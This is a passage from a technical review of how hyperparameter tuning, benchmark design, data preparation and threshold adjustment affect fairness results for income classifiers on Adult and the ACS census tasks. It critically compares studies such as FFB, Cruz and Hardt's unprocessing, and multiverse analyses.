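*FairRF* (2026), by d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues, also tunes random forests. The method searches over the number of trees, their depth and three other settings, along with the share of training records in which it flips the recorded sex. That share is always at least 10%, so the experiments don't test tuning alone. Flipping half of the records makes the sex column useless to the model. Flipping all of them reverses the column, so the model applies to women whatever it learned from the column about men.

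The search looks for forests with high accuracy and a small demographic parity gap. Over 20 random splits of Adult, it compares with a forest tuned on unaltered data as follows:

| Measure | Tuned forest | FairRF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% ± 0.2 | 85.6% ± 0.4 |
| Demographic parity gap | 19.1 ± 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.5 |
| True positive rate gap | 8.0 ± 2.2 | 9.4 ± 2.6 |

The demographic parity gap fell by 2.7 points, far more than chance would explain. The true positive rate gap, which measures equal opportunity, did not improve and may have grown. D'Aloisio and colleagues report that, across all their datasets, optimising demographic parity also improved the other fairness measures, but this was not true of equal opportunity between women and men on Adult.

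The higher accuracy is puzzling because the baseline came from a grid search over the same forest settings, which should have found a forest about as accurate. The paper is also inconsistent about which records guided the search, naming the validation records in one passage and the test records in another. If the search used the test records, FairRF's results are too favourable.

### Does dropout make the gap more stable?

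Ganesh and colleagues also varied dropout in the ACSIncome experiments that separated data order from initial weights. Without dropout, the gaps of runs that shared a data order had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation fell to 0.88 with a dropout rate of 10%, 0.85 with 20% and 0.80 with 30%. They conclude that suitable regularisation can somewhat reduce the effect of randomness on fairness.

The correlation alone can't support that conclusion. If the variance of the gap is the sum of a part due to data order and a part due to everything else, the correlation is the first part divided by the total. It falls if data order matters less or if other sources of noise grow. The table sets the variance without dropout to 100 and shows two ways to get a correlation of 0.80.

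| Case | Due to data order | Due to everything else | Total | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 94 | 6 | 100 | 0.94 |
| Dropout only reduces the effect of data order | 24 | 6 | 30 | 0.80 |
| Dropout only adds other noise | 94 | 23.5 | 117.5 | 0.80 |

Ganesh and colleagues' plots suggest that dropout had a mixed effect on how much the fairness gap varied between runs. According to their caption, the overall range of gaps shrank with dropout, but the range across runs with the same data order grew. This is some evidence that dropout steadied the gap overall, although a range depends on a few extreme runs, and they report no standard deviations.

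Their set-up also leaves out part of dropout's randomness. The code sets the random seed to the epoch number at the start of every epoch, so all runs shuffle the data in the same way and drop the same units at the same point in training. The effects still differ between runs with different initial weights, because the same unit has a different function in each network. This may explain the spread in those runs' results. With ordinary seeds, each run would drop different units, which could add more variation. Changing every seed at each dropout rate and comparing the standard deviations of the final gaps would test this.

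### Choosing which units to switch off

*NeuFair* (Dasu, Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues, 2024) searches a trained network for units to switch off permanently, whereas dropout is normally used only during training. The Adult network had 256 units in three hidden layers, and the search could remove between 2 and 50 of them. It switches one unit on or off at a time and keeps any change that lowers the equalized odds gap (the larger of the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate). It sometimes accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. It applies a penalty if the F1 score falls below 98% of its original value.

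After a one-hour search for each of ten seeds, the average gap between women and men fell from 9.7 to 5.6 points on the validation records that guided the search. The improvement carried over fully to separate test records, where the gap fell from 11.6 to 7.3 points, while accuracy went from 85.1% to 84.9% and F1 from 0.667 to 0.652. Some other improvements carried over only partly. The gap between racial groups on Adult fell by 5.1 points on validation records but by 3.3 on test records, and the gap between age groups in a bank's marketing data fell by 12.9 points on validation records but by 7.4 on test records.

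Removing units may improve fairness partly by lowering the network's scores. Dasu and colleagues observe that networks predict fewer positives as they lose more units, and use this to explain why accuracy rose on three other datasets while F1 fell. Raising the decision threshold also reduces the number of positives, without a search for which units to remove. Comparing the two methods at the same number of predicted high incomes would show how much the choice of units contributes to the improvement.

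### Tuning can reverse a conclusion

Settings that suit one training method may not suit another, and *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy* (Santana de Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person. The training procedure does this by capping each record's influence on the weights and adding random noise. Earlier studies had found that private training harms small groups most, but they usually kept most of the settings that worked best for an ordinary network.

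Santana de Oliveira and colleagues ran separate hyperparameter searches for private and ordinary networks. They varied the activation function (ReLU or tanh), dropout rate, learning rate, batch size, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and number of hidden layers, and chose the settings with the highest AUROC. They used a 10% sample of the Californian records for ACSIncome and ACSEmployment rather than Adult. Each gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest values among all groups defined by sex and race, averaged over ten runs.

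| Task and measure | Ordinary network | Private, with the ordinary network's settings | Private, with its own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome, AUROC | 0.888 | 0.816 | 0.882 |
| ACSIncome, demographic parity gap | 42.2 | 61.1 | 25.6 |
| ACSIncome, equalized odds gap | 43.6 | 85.0 | 37.6 |
| ACSEmployment, AUROC | 0.884 | 0.811 | 0.870 |
| ACSEmployment, demographic parity gap | 43.8 | 53.2 | 31.5 |
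| ACSEmployment, equalized odds gap | 58.8 | 66.2 | 28.7 |

With its own settings, the private network had smaller fairness gaps than the ordinary network and almost the same AUROC. With settings borrowed from the ordinary network, it had larger gaps, and that result alone would suggest that privacy makes models less fair. A looser privacy guarantee can't explain the difference, because the private network with borrowed settings had the weaker guarantee in its final training run.

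The measured gaps are probably too large, because some combinations of sex and race have few people in a 10% sample, and noise in small groups biases the difference between the highest and lowest rates upward. This bias affects all three networks, so it is less likely to explain the differences between them. The experiment changed all the settings together, so it doesn't show how much dropout or the activation function contributed.

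A poorly tuned baseline can instead make a debiasing method look better than it is. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) carefully tuned ordinary image classifiers on seven datasets before comparing them with debiased ones. Most debiasing methods did not significantly outperform the tuned baseline once accuracy was taken into account. The optimiser and its learning rate clearly affected both fairness and accuracy, while depth, batch size and weight decay mattered less.

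The learning rate was also the most important setting for Perrone and colleagues' networks on Adult. The weaker effect of weight decay may not carry over to Adult, because image classifiers often start from weights learned on other images, while networks for Adult usually start from random weights. Tan and colleagues also chose as their baseline the model whose accuracy in each group was closest to the best that any candidate reached for that group. This baseline used no debiasing method, but it is harder to beat than one chosen for overall accuracy because the selection favoured models that did well for both groups.

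## Benchmarks that compare debiasing methods under many settings

A benchmark can train every debiasing method with the same settings or tune each method separately. Shared settings prevent a method from winning because its inventors used a larger network or cleaner data. But they can also suit some methods better than others, just as settings borrowed from an ordinary network made private training look unfair. The largest benchmark that includes Adult uses shared settings. A later study reran its code under seven combinations of settings. Another study found a way to compare trained models whose settings differ.

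### One setup for every method

Han and colleagues built their benchmark, FFB, because published results were too inconsistent to compare. The accuracies on Adult in the earlier papers they list differ by up to 17 points. FFB prepares every tabular dataset in the same way and gives every method the same network, optimiser and stopping rule. It covers 14 datasets and took 45,079 training runs. The seven debiasing methods all act during training:

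| Method | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| DiffDP, DiffEOdd, DiffEOpp | A smooth version of the gap in demographic parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity |
| PRemover | The information that predictions carry about the group |
| HSIC | Statistical dependence between predictions and the group, measured over pairs of people |
| AdvDebias | An adversary's success at guessing the group from the predictions |
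| LAFTR | An adversary's success at guessing the group from the network's internal representation |

Han and colleagues conclude that HSIC gives the best trade-off overall. The name stands for Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, and the usual estimate from a batch of $n$ people is

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The matrix $K$ records how similar each pair of people's scores are, $L$ records whether the two people belong to the same group, and $H$ subtracts averages. The result is large when, for example, people with similar scores tend to be of the same sex. Adding it to the loss pushes the network towards scores that are independent of sex.

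The ranking has limited relevance to error rates because it is based on plots of accuracy or AUROC against two measures of demographic parity, one computed from predictions and the other from the whole distribution of scores. A method can do well on both parity measures and still leave a large gap in false negative rates (FNR) between groups. The plots also divide each result by the baseline's and pool the datasets, so they don't show which method is best on Adult. HSIC did especially well on tabular data and worse on images.

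FFB ends training when the learning rate falls below 0.00001. This depends only on the schedule, so nobody can choose to stop a run when the fairness gap happens to be small. The rate falls tenfold every 50 steps according to the main text, but only halves according to the appendix. From a starting rate of 0.001, training would last 150 steps under the first schedule and 350 under the second. The settings table lists 150. A step is probably an epoch, since 150 batches would cover Adult's training records only about four times.

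FFB has a training set and a test set, and the paper mentions no validation set. This does no harm if the settings are fixed in advance, but anyone who uses the code to choose settings can only compare them on the test set. The number of runs can also mislead, because most of the 45,079 runs vary the dataset, protected attribute, method, control parameter or seed. Every method on Adult uses the same layers, batch size and learning rate, so the benchmark can't show whether HSIC would still perform best with different ones.

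### Why adversarial debiasing is hard to control

For most methods in FFB, a larger control parameter gave a smaller demographic parity gap and somewhat lower accuracy. For AdvDebias, however, changing the control parameter did not move the results predictably, and they were scattered across the plots without forming a trade-off curve.

This finding applies to one version of the method. For stability, Han and colleagues used gradient reversal, which trains the predictor to raise the adversary's loss but omits the projection term in the 2018 formula. They also tried fixed control parameters from 0.2 to 4, while Zhang and colleagues had to let theirs grow during training. LAFTR also uses an adversary and had the steadiest fairness results of all the methods, so an adversary alone isn't enough to make training unstable.

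Fairlearn's developers had similar trouble on Adult with an implementation closer to the 2018 method. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* warns that "mode collapse seems a real problem on this dataset", meaning that the predictor gives nearly everyone the same answer. It adds that a high learning rate can make training diverge, and reports that networks with a single hidden layer worked best.

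Its example uses one layer of 200 leaky ReLU units, and lowers the learning rate and raises the control parameter during training. Every 50 steps, the code checks the demographic parity gap, the accuracy and the share of people predicted to have high incomes. Over three successive checks, that share went from 60% to 5% to 9%, and accuracy went from 61% to 80% to 81%. Training then stopped because the gap was under 3 points, accuracy was above 80% and the model had not collapsed. A slightly different stopping condition would have produced a different model.

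On the held-out records, the model had an accuracy of 80.6% and a demographic parity gap of 3.3 points. It predicted high incomes for 6.8% of women and 10.2% of men. Combined with the accuracy for each sex and the shares of high earners in the whole dataset, these figures imply that it found about 40% of high-earning women and 26% of high-earning men. The FNR gap is therefore about 14 points, which is larger than an ordinary network's and in the opposite direction. Fairlearn correctly presents the model's low gap as a success on demographic parity.

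### The same methods under seven settings

In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) argue that when debiasing methods are compared under a single setup, the choice of setup can determine which method performs best. They used FFB's code, seven tabular datasets and the same seven methods, and varied the batch size, learning rate and hidden layers. On Adult, they compared racial groups rather than women and men. They trained every network for 150 epochs and recorded its results after the last epoch.

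These are the seven combinations for Adult. The last column is a separate estimate, based on the assumption that four fifths of the 45,222 complete records were used for training.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Units in each hidden layer | Weight updates in 150 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 512, 256 | 5,400 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 64 | 5,400 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 512, 256, 256, 64 | 5,400 |
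| 128 | 0.01 | 512, 256 | 42,000 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 512, 256 | 42,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 | 512, 256 | 1,350 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | 512, 256 | 1,350 |

No method performed best under all settings. HSIC had a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than PRemover and DiffDP under the original benchmark's settings, but they matched or beat it under others. With a batch size of 4,096 and a learning rate of 0.1, most of the methods that had done well under other settings failed to converge, while AdvDebias and LAFTR, which had not stood out under those settings, gave good fairness scores.

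The success of the two adversarial methods in that setting is hard to interpret because a network that predicts a low income for everyone also looks perfectly fair. Ganesh and colleagues show accuracy in their plots but describe the result in terms of fairness. They suggest that such settings suit people who need fast training and can accept worse performance. People working with a dataset as small as Adult rarely need to give up performance for speed, since an ordinary run took Ganesh and colleagues under two minutes.

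Batch size may affect the methods in two ways that the experiment can't separate. With a fixed number of epochs, a network trained on batches of 128 gets about 30 times as many weight updates as one trained on batches of 4,096. Smaller batches also mean that each fairness penalty is calculated from fewer people. The smaller racial group is roughly a tenth of FFB's version of Adult, and about 15% of non-white people are high earners. DiffEOpp would therefore estimate that group's true positive rate from about two high earners in a batch of 128, compared with about 60 in a batch of 4,096.

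Ganesh and colleagues attribute HSIC's poor results on COMPAS and German Credit to a similar weakness. Those datasets are small, so FFB uses batches of 32, which contain 496 pairs of people, compared with more than 500,000 in a batch of 1,024. Most of the datasets in the benchmark are large, so pooling them concealed the problem.

Their explanation of why LAFTR did well on COMPAS is less convincing. They suggest that learning a fair representation is easier there because COMPAS has the fewest inputs. But Han and colleagues' table lists 405 inputs for COMPAS and 101 for Adult, so either the table or the explanation is wrong.

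### Three competitive methods, and how to choose between them

Ganesh and colleagues then pooled the runs from all seven combinations and kept only each method's Pareto front. On Adult, they single out DiffDP, PRemover and HSIC as having excellent trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity. On German Credit, all seven methods were competitive. They conclude that most methods can perform about equally well after tuning, so researchers should also consider properties such as training time and the stability of individual predictions.

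They measure stability by ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction differs between at least two models in a set of similarly accurate ones. The table gives their results for Adult under the default settings.

| Method | Ambiguity | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.17 | 1 min 40 s |
| HSIC | 0.28 | 2 min |
| DiffDP | 0.30 | 1 min 40 s |
| LAFTR | 0.32 | 1 min 50 s |
| PRemover | 0.34 | 2 min |
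| DiffEOdd | 0.37 | 1 min 45 s |
| DiffEOpp | 0.42 | 1 min 45 s |
| AdvDebias | 0.47 | 1 min 40 s |

Even without debiasing, one person in six gets a prediction that depends on which of several equally good models the researcher trained. With AdvDebias, the share is nearly one in two. Training times on Adult differ by at most 20 seconds, so DiffDP's speed is a reason to choose it only when a search needs thousands of runs.

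The increase in ambiguity from 0.17 to between 0.28 and 0.47 may be partly an artefact, because ambiguity grows with the number of models in the set. If 90% of models predict a low income for someone, the predictions of three models differ 27% of the time, and those of ten models differ 65% of the time. The paper doesn't report the number of models in each set or whether a debiasing method's set mixes its three control parameters. If a set does mix them, it is larger than the baseline's, and some predictions change because the penalty got stronger rather than because training is arbitrary.

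### Choosing a Pareto front from test results

The best method changes with the settings, which is enough to reject a ranking based on one configuration. The claim that tuned methods perform about equally well needs more support, because Ganesh and colleagues appear to have drawn the fronts from the same test results they report. They took their setup from FFB and mention no validation set.

A front chosen this way is too optimistic, for the same reason as picking the best run. Seven combinations and three control parameters give 21 runs per method for each seed. If all 21 had the same true gap, the smallest measured gap would be about 1.9 standard deviations below the average. In Han and colleagues' baseline runs on Adult, the gaps between racial groups had standard deviations of 0.7 points for demographic parity and 2.9 points for equal opportunity. With that much variation, the best of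 21 runs would look about 1.4 points too fair on the first measure and 5.5 on the second.

This bias can hide differences between methods, because noisier methods gain more from it. Suppose one method's gap has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs and another's has 3 points. Taking the best of 21 runs lowers the first method's gap by 1.9 points and the second's by 5.7. The two would then appear equal if the steadier method's average gap were 3.8 points smaller. The noise is probably too small to produce the whole result for demographic parity on Adult, but it could produce much of the result for the equalized odds and equal opportunity fronts in the appendix.

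The experiment also covers only some of the settings a researcher can tune. Ganesh and colleagues used no weight decay and did not vary the activation function. Their control parameters stop at 1.8 for the gap penalties and 450 for HSIC, less than half of the largest values in FFB, so their fronts give less information about models with very small gaps. "Most methods" overstates the result for Adult, where the text names three of seven. DiffEOdd and DiffEOpp were at a disadvantage in the main plots because neither targets demographic parity.

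### Undoing the fairness adjustment

Even after every method is tuned, one model can have higher accuracy while another has a smaller fairness gap, so neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt (2023) solve this in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* by adjusting both models to the same gap, which lets them compare the models on accuracy alone.

They do so with separate decision thresholds for each group. Raising or lowering a group's threshold $t$ traces out its ROC curve, the set of FPR and TPR pairs that the model's scores allow for that group. Choosing at random between two thresholds reaches any point on the straight line between their two pairs. For a limit $r$, Cruz and Hardt find the most accurate combination of points, one per group, that satisfies

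$$|FPR_a - FPR_b| \le r \quad\text{and}\quad |TPR_a - TPR_b| \le r$$

for every pair of groups $a$ and $b$. This is a linear program, which standard software usually solves in seconds. Setting $r=0$ gives the exact equalized odds of the 2016 method. Removing the limit gives the most accurate classifier that the scores allow, and this is what they call unprocessing.

In this invented example, model A was trained normally and model B was trained with a debiasing method. The gap is the larger of the FPR and TPR gaps.

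| Model | As trained | Thresholds chosen for accuracy alone | Most accurate with a gap of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87.0%, gap 7 | 87.0%, gap 7 | 86.0% |
| B | 84.5%, gap 1 | 85.5%, gap 8 | 84.5% |

As trained, model A is more accurate and model B is fairer. When thresholds are chosen only for accuracy, A is 1.5 points more accurate, so its scores contain more information about income. A is also more accurate when both models have a fairness gap of 1 point, so B looked useful only because nobody had adjusted A's thresholds.

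Model A doesn't change in the middle column because its thresholds were already the best. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a high income in every group, then a threshold of 0.5 maximises accuracy in every group. Ordinary training tends to produce such scores, but debiasing usually distorts them. Unprocessing corrects for the distortion.

The full experiment went as follows:

1. Divide the records into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
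2. Train 50 random configurations of each of 20 algorithms. The algorithms are boosted trees, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression, alone or combined with one of five debiasing methods where the software allows it.
3. Unprocess all 1,000 models on the validation records.
4. Select the single model with the highest unprocessed accuracy, ignoring fairness.
5. Adjust that model's thresholds for each limit $r$, in steps of 1 percentage point.
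6. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on the test records.

Cruz and Hardt did this for five census tasks, including ACSIncome, with four racial groups and again with two. They also used a medical survey called MEPS, which brought the total to 11,000 models. In every case, the curve from the selected model matched or beat every other model, within 95% confidence intervals. The selected model always used boosted trees. On three of the five census tasks with four groups, it was trained with a debiasing method, which apparently improved the scores themselves.

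This result is stronger evidence than the fronts in *Different Horses* because of how the model was selected. Cruz and Hardt chose their one model on validation records, while any of its 1,000 competitors could score well on the test records by chance. Any bias from picking the best run therefore worked against threshold adjustment. However, "matched" includes cases where the intervals were too wide to separate the models, which happened most often on the smallest dataset.

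Theory also supports this result. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, adjusting its thresholds is close to the best any method can do. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, add that errors in the scores hurt performance more when the fairness limit is strict. In 2017, Woodworth and colleagues constructed cases where the available models can't represent the true probabilities and adjusting thresholds does worse than training with a fairness constraint. Cruz and Hardt found no such case among their real datasets.

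### Does threshold adjustment win on Adult?

Cruz and Hardt did not include Adult. The dataset closest to it in size in their study is MEPS, with 49,075 records, 15,675 of them used for testing. Their conclusion also held on MEPS, but with the widest confidence intervals in the study. They suggest that models trained on smaller datasets may produce scores further from the true probabilities, in which case the theoretical guarantee for threshold adjustment no longer holds. This could also apply to Adult, which is similarly small.

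The documentation for error-parity, the Python package that Cruz and Hardt released, includes an example on Adult. With one seed, ordinary boosted trees had an accuracy of 87.0% and an equalized odds gap of 6.7 points between women and men. A debiasing method called exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of reweighted models, reached 86.7% and 5.0 points, and took about two minutes. The example plots threshold-adjustment curves for both but doesn't print their values. The 1.7-point difference between the gaps comes from a single seed, so it isn't enough to show which method is fairer.

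The 2018 confusion matrices allow a rough comparison between adversarial training and changing predictions at random. Suppose the predictions of Zhang and colleagues' undebiased logistic regression are changed at random, from high to low for 8.7% of the men with high predictions and from low to high for 6.0% of the women with low ones. Both sexes then have an FPR of 8.4% and an FNR of 42.2%, and accuracy is 83.6%. Adversarial training reached 84.5%, 0.9 points higher, with gaps between the sexes almost as small. Separate thresholds would also beat random changes, because they change the predictions of people near the threshold instead of people chosen at random, but the matrices don't contain enough information to calculate by how much.

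Two papers compare threshold adjustment with other methods on Adult and reach opposite conclusions. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) built a Pareto front by applying decision rules to the scores of a logistic regression. This front clearly dominated that of an earlier method by Liu and Vicente, which optimises accuracy and fairness together during training. The paper made this comparison with only one other method, and it measured fairness by disparate impact, which does not use true income.

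*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports results for women and men that at first sight directly contradict Cruz and Hardt. Threshold adjustment had an accuracy of 80.3% ± 0.8 and an EO gap of 2.1 points. The paper's own penalty, applied during training, had a higher accuracy of 83.3% ± 0.5 and nearly the same gap, 2.3 points.

The debiasing method probably doesn't explain the whole difference between threshold adjustment and the penalty, because the models also differed in other ways. The AUROC was 0.84 for threshold adjustment and 0.90 for the penalty, while Han and colleagues' ordinary network reached 0.91 on Adult. Changing the thresholds doesn't alter how a model ranks people within a group, so the lower AUROC suggests that threshold adjustment started from a weaker model. The constraints may also have differed. The penalised model had a demographic parity gap of only 2.4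 points. Given Adult's shares of high earners, a model with a gap that small and both error-rate gaps within 2.3 points could not exceed about 81% accuracy. The EO gap therefore probably covers only the true positive rate. If threshold adjustment equalised the false positive rate as well, it met a stricter constraint. Unprocessing both models would settle how much of the difference is due to the debiasing method.

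Other benchmarks show where threshold adjustment might lose its advantage. *ABCFair* (2024) evaluated methods on both their yes-or-no predictions and the underlying scores. Exponentiated gradient and error-parity performed much worse on scores, because neither is designed to make scores fair. This matters to a bank that ranks applicants by score, but it doesn't affect the FPR and FNR gaps. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that adjusting predictions after training gave the most reliable trade-offs, but it trained its models on synthetic data produced under differential privacy. Among these methods, reject option classification was the most consistent and calibrated equalized odds the least.

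The methods in FFB don't need to know a person's group at prediction time, and Xian and Zhao's algorithm can also adjust predictions after training without it. The algorithm estimates the probability that a person belongs to each group and shifts the decision accordingly. On Adult, the relationship column would make the estimate for sex very accurate for married people. Where using sex directly is unacceptable, it is a legal and ethical question whether such a rule is acceptable.

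Boosted trees had the best scores in all of Cruz and Hardt's experiments, so part of threshold adjustment's advantage over debiased networks came from the type of model. The results therefore do not show that threshold adjustment would always win in a study that compares debiasing methods on one fixed neural network. A fair comparison in such a study would take the same network without debiasing and set a separate threshold for each group, so that its fairness gap matches that of each debiased version in turn.

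### Do rankings on Adult carry over to other datasets?

Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, assembled 44 tabular datasets into a collection called FairGround. They combined each dataset with its protected attributes to get 136 scenarios, such as Adult by race. They ran seven debiasing methods and a logistic regression baseline on every scenario with five seeds, each with its own data split, for a total of 5,440 models.

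A method for learning fair representations, a grid search over reweighted models and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably, and no method was consistently best. Many interventions changed a measure by no more than 1 point. The fair-representation method sometimes failed outright, and adversarial debiasing often improved fairness while greatly reducing predictive performance.

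Simson and colleagues also found that four of the seven methods ever came first on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit, the three most popular datasets. Across all 44 datasets, every method came first at least once on their error-rate measure, and all but one did on demographic parity. A researcher who used only the three popular datasets would therefore have dismissed three methods that sometimes come first on other datasets.

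Chance explains some of this, because a larger collection of datasets is almost bound to produce more winners. If the winner on each dataset were drawn at random from seven methods, a given method would have a 37% chance of winning at least once in three datasets and a 99.9% chance in 44. The changes in rank across scenarios are better evidence that results on one dataset don't transfer to others, though they also include noise from the seeds and splits.

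Sampling noise is large for Adult. FairGround lists 32,560 rows for the dataset, so it apparently uses only the supplied training file. If 30% of those rows were held out for testing, as in the package's example code, each test set would contain about 350 high-earning women, and the FNR gap between women and men would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Simson and colleagues' formula for the equalized odds difference includes only the TPR gap, so it has the same standard error.

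FairGround can't settle the question about threshold adjustment either, because it is unclear which post-training method was tested. The text names Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds, but the results table lists calibrated equalized odds, a different algorithm that left gaps of about 60 points on Adult in Zhao and Ng's experiments. If Simson and colleagues ran calibrated equalized odds, its failure to come out best on the popular datasets is weak evidence about properly chosen thresholds.

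To find out when rankings might transfer between datasets, Simson and colleagues trained random forests to predict each method's effect from properties of the dataset. For the TPR gap, how well the other columns predict the protected attribute was influential for every method, although the proportions of yes-or-no and whole-number columns mattered more for adversarial debiasing. Adult is an extreme case when sex is the protected attribute, because its relationship column helps predict sex. A method that does well on Adult can handle columns that reveal sex, but this may give it no advantage on a dataset without such columns.

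Adult is not a complete outlier, though. Simson and colleagues built a collection of 22 scenarios by repeatedly adding the one whose pattern of results correlated least with those already chosen, until no remaining scenario had a negative average correlation. The collection includes no version of Adult, so the effects of the seven methods on Adult did not, on average, correlate negatively with their effects in the 22 chosen scenarios. The average correlation could still be zero, so this does not show that the best method on Adult will be the best one elsewhere.

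## Studies of data preparation, selective reporting and published practice

Two teams can use the same network, seed and debiasing method on Adult and still get different fairness gaps because they prepared the data differently. Before training, researchers choose which columns to keep, how to group people by race and what counts as a high income. They later choose whom to test the model on and which results to publish.

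### Trying every combination of choices

Multiverse analysis measures how much such choices affect the results. The analyst lists the plausible options for each decision, runs the analysis with every combination and examines the whole range of results. Psychologists introduced the method in response to their field's replication crisis.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted the method to fairness. They did not use Adult, partly because of its $50,000 cut-off. They chose ACSPublicCoverage, a newer census task in which the model predicts whether someone under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance. They compared racial groups and crossed nine decisions:

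| Decision | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Columns to remove | None, race, sex, or both | 4 |
| Racial groups to drop from the training data | None, or one of four selections | 5 |
| Rescaling of numerical columns | Yes or no | 2 |
| Age | Exact, ten-year bands, or three or four equal-sized groups | 4 |
| Income | Exact, $10,000 bands, or three or four equal-sized groups | 4 |
| Coding of ordered categories | Separate yes-or-no columns, or one numbered column | 2 |
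| Model | Logistic regression, elastic net, random forest or boosted trees | 4 |
| Balancing of the training and test sets | None, by outcome, by race, or by both | 4 |
| Decision threshold | A score of 0.5, or a cut-off that separates 10% or 25% of people from the rest | 3 |

Together these make 61,440 combinations. The equalized odds gap ranged from 0 to 100 points, its entire possible range. The gap is defined here as the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, each measured between the two racial groups furthest apart. It correlated only weakly with performance, as measured by the F1 score (0.15).

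Simson and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation each decision explained. Balancing the training and test sets accounted for 37.5%, the decision threshold for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for another 31.3%. Every other decision and interaction, including the choice of model, explained less than 1%.

Surprisingly, balancing the sets mattered more than choosing between logistic regression and boosted trees. This is probably because some groups were very small. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the training data, so even a test set of 100,000 people would contain only about ten of its members. Each way of balancing the sets puts different members of the small groups in the test set, and with so few people, a group's error rate can easily be 0% or 100%. These rates affect the gap because it is always calculated from the most extreme groups.

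Simson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and found that the same decisions were important, but this doesn't rule out this explanation. If each repeat used one seed throughout, each balancing method would again have produced its own small group of test people. The choice of balancing method would then have seemed important even if a different method looked fairest in each repeat.

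A range of 100 points therefore does not indicate the size of the gap between women and men on Adult, where both groups are large. The threshold is more likely to matter on Adult too, because it had a large effect in the seed experiments on a harder version of the dataset.

Training about 600 models, a random 1% of the 61,440 combinations, is enough to find the decisions that matter most. The importances estimated from this sample had an average correlation of 0.996 with the full results, but the sample was much less reliable for ranking the minor decisions.

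### One model with 28 scores

In a second study, Simson and colleagues used the same trained models and changed only how they measured the gap. They either compared all racial groups separately or compared white people with everyone else, either kept or dropped the small groups, and tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. This gave 28 scores for each model.

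For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 90 points apart. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 64 points under the standard evaluation and zero under another. Small groups probably account for much of this variation too, because a subset such as San Francisco contains even fewer of their members. Merging all minorities into one group makes the gap less noisy but hides any differences between them, and researchers who study race on Adult face the same choice.

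### Moving the $50,000 cut-off

The donors of Adult recorded only whether each person earned more than $50,000, so nobody can test another cut-off on the original file. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from survey records that include exact incomes, so they could test other cut-offs. The median income in 1994 was $26,000, and the $50,000 cut-off was at the 76th percentile for the whole population and the 88th for Black people.

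They raised the income cut-off in steps from $6,000 to about $70,000. At each step they trained boosted trees, first without debiasing and then with three methods for reaching demographic parity: learned fair representations, exponentiated gradient and separate thresholds for each group. Accuracy and the size of the gaps changed substantially with the cut-off. Removing the demographic parity gap reduced accuracy much more at a cut-off of about $25,000 than at about $50,000.

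One likely reason is that a high cut-off limits how large the demographic parity gap can be. If only 2% of people earn more than the cut-off, an accurate model predicts high incomes for very few people in any group, so equalising the share of each group predicted to have a high income changes few predictions. When the cut-off is near the median, equalising these shares can mean changing many correct predictions.

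The cut-off also changed the trade-off between fairness measures. When exponentiated gradient enforced demographic parity, the remaining gap in true positive rate grew steadily as the cut-off rose. The method could therefore appear to do little harm to equal opportunity in a paper that used $25,000 but a lot of harm in one that used $60,000. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* also warns that some numerical results on Adult may be artefacts of the cut-off.

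Ding and colleagues found that at high income cut-offs, the confidence intervals for equal opportunity were too wide to compare methods meaningfully. A lower cut-off would narrow them. If it were low enough that a third of the women in Adult's test file counted as high earners, there would be about 1,800 high-earning women instead of 590. If the false negative rate for women stayed the same, its standard error would fall from about 2.1 percentage points to 1.2.

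### The replacement datasets

Ding and colleagues built five new tasks from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Their Python package, folktables, provides each task for every state and Puerto Rico and for each year from 2014 to 2018. The table shows the national versions for 2018.

| Task | What the model predicts | People | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of boosted trees |
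|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Having a job | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

ACSIncome uses the same $50,000 cut-off as Adult so that it can replace the older dataset, although folktables also offers other cut-offs. The cut-off is closer to the median in ACSIncome, where 37% of people earn more than $50,000, compared with 24% in Adult.

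More data makes a gap easier to measure but doesn't make it smaller. Boosted trees without debiasing had a true positive rate of 58.0% for white people and 46.5% for Black people on the rebuilt Adult data, a gap of 11.5 points. On the larger ACSIncome dataset, the rates were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points.

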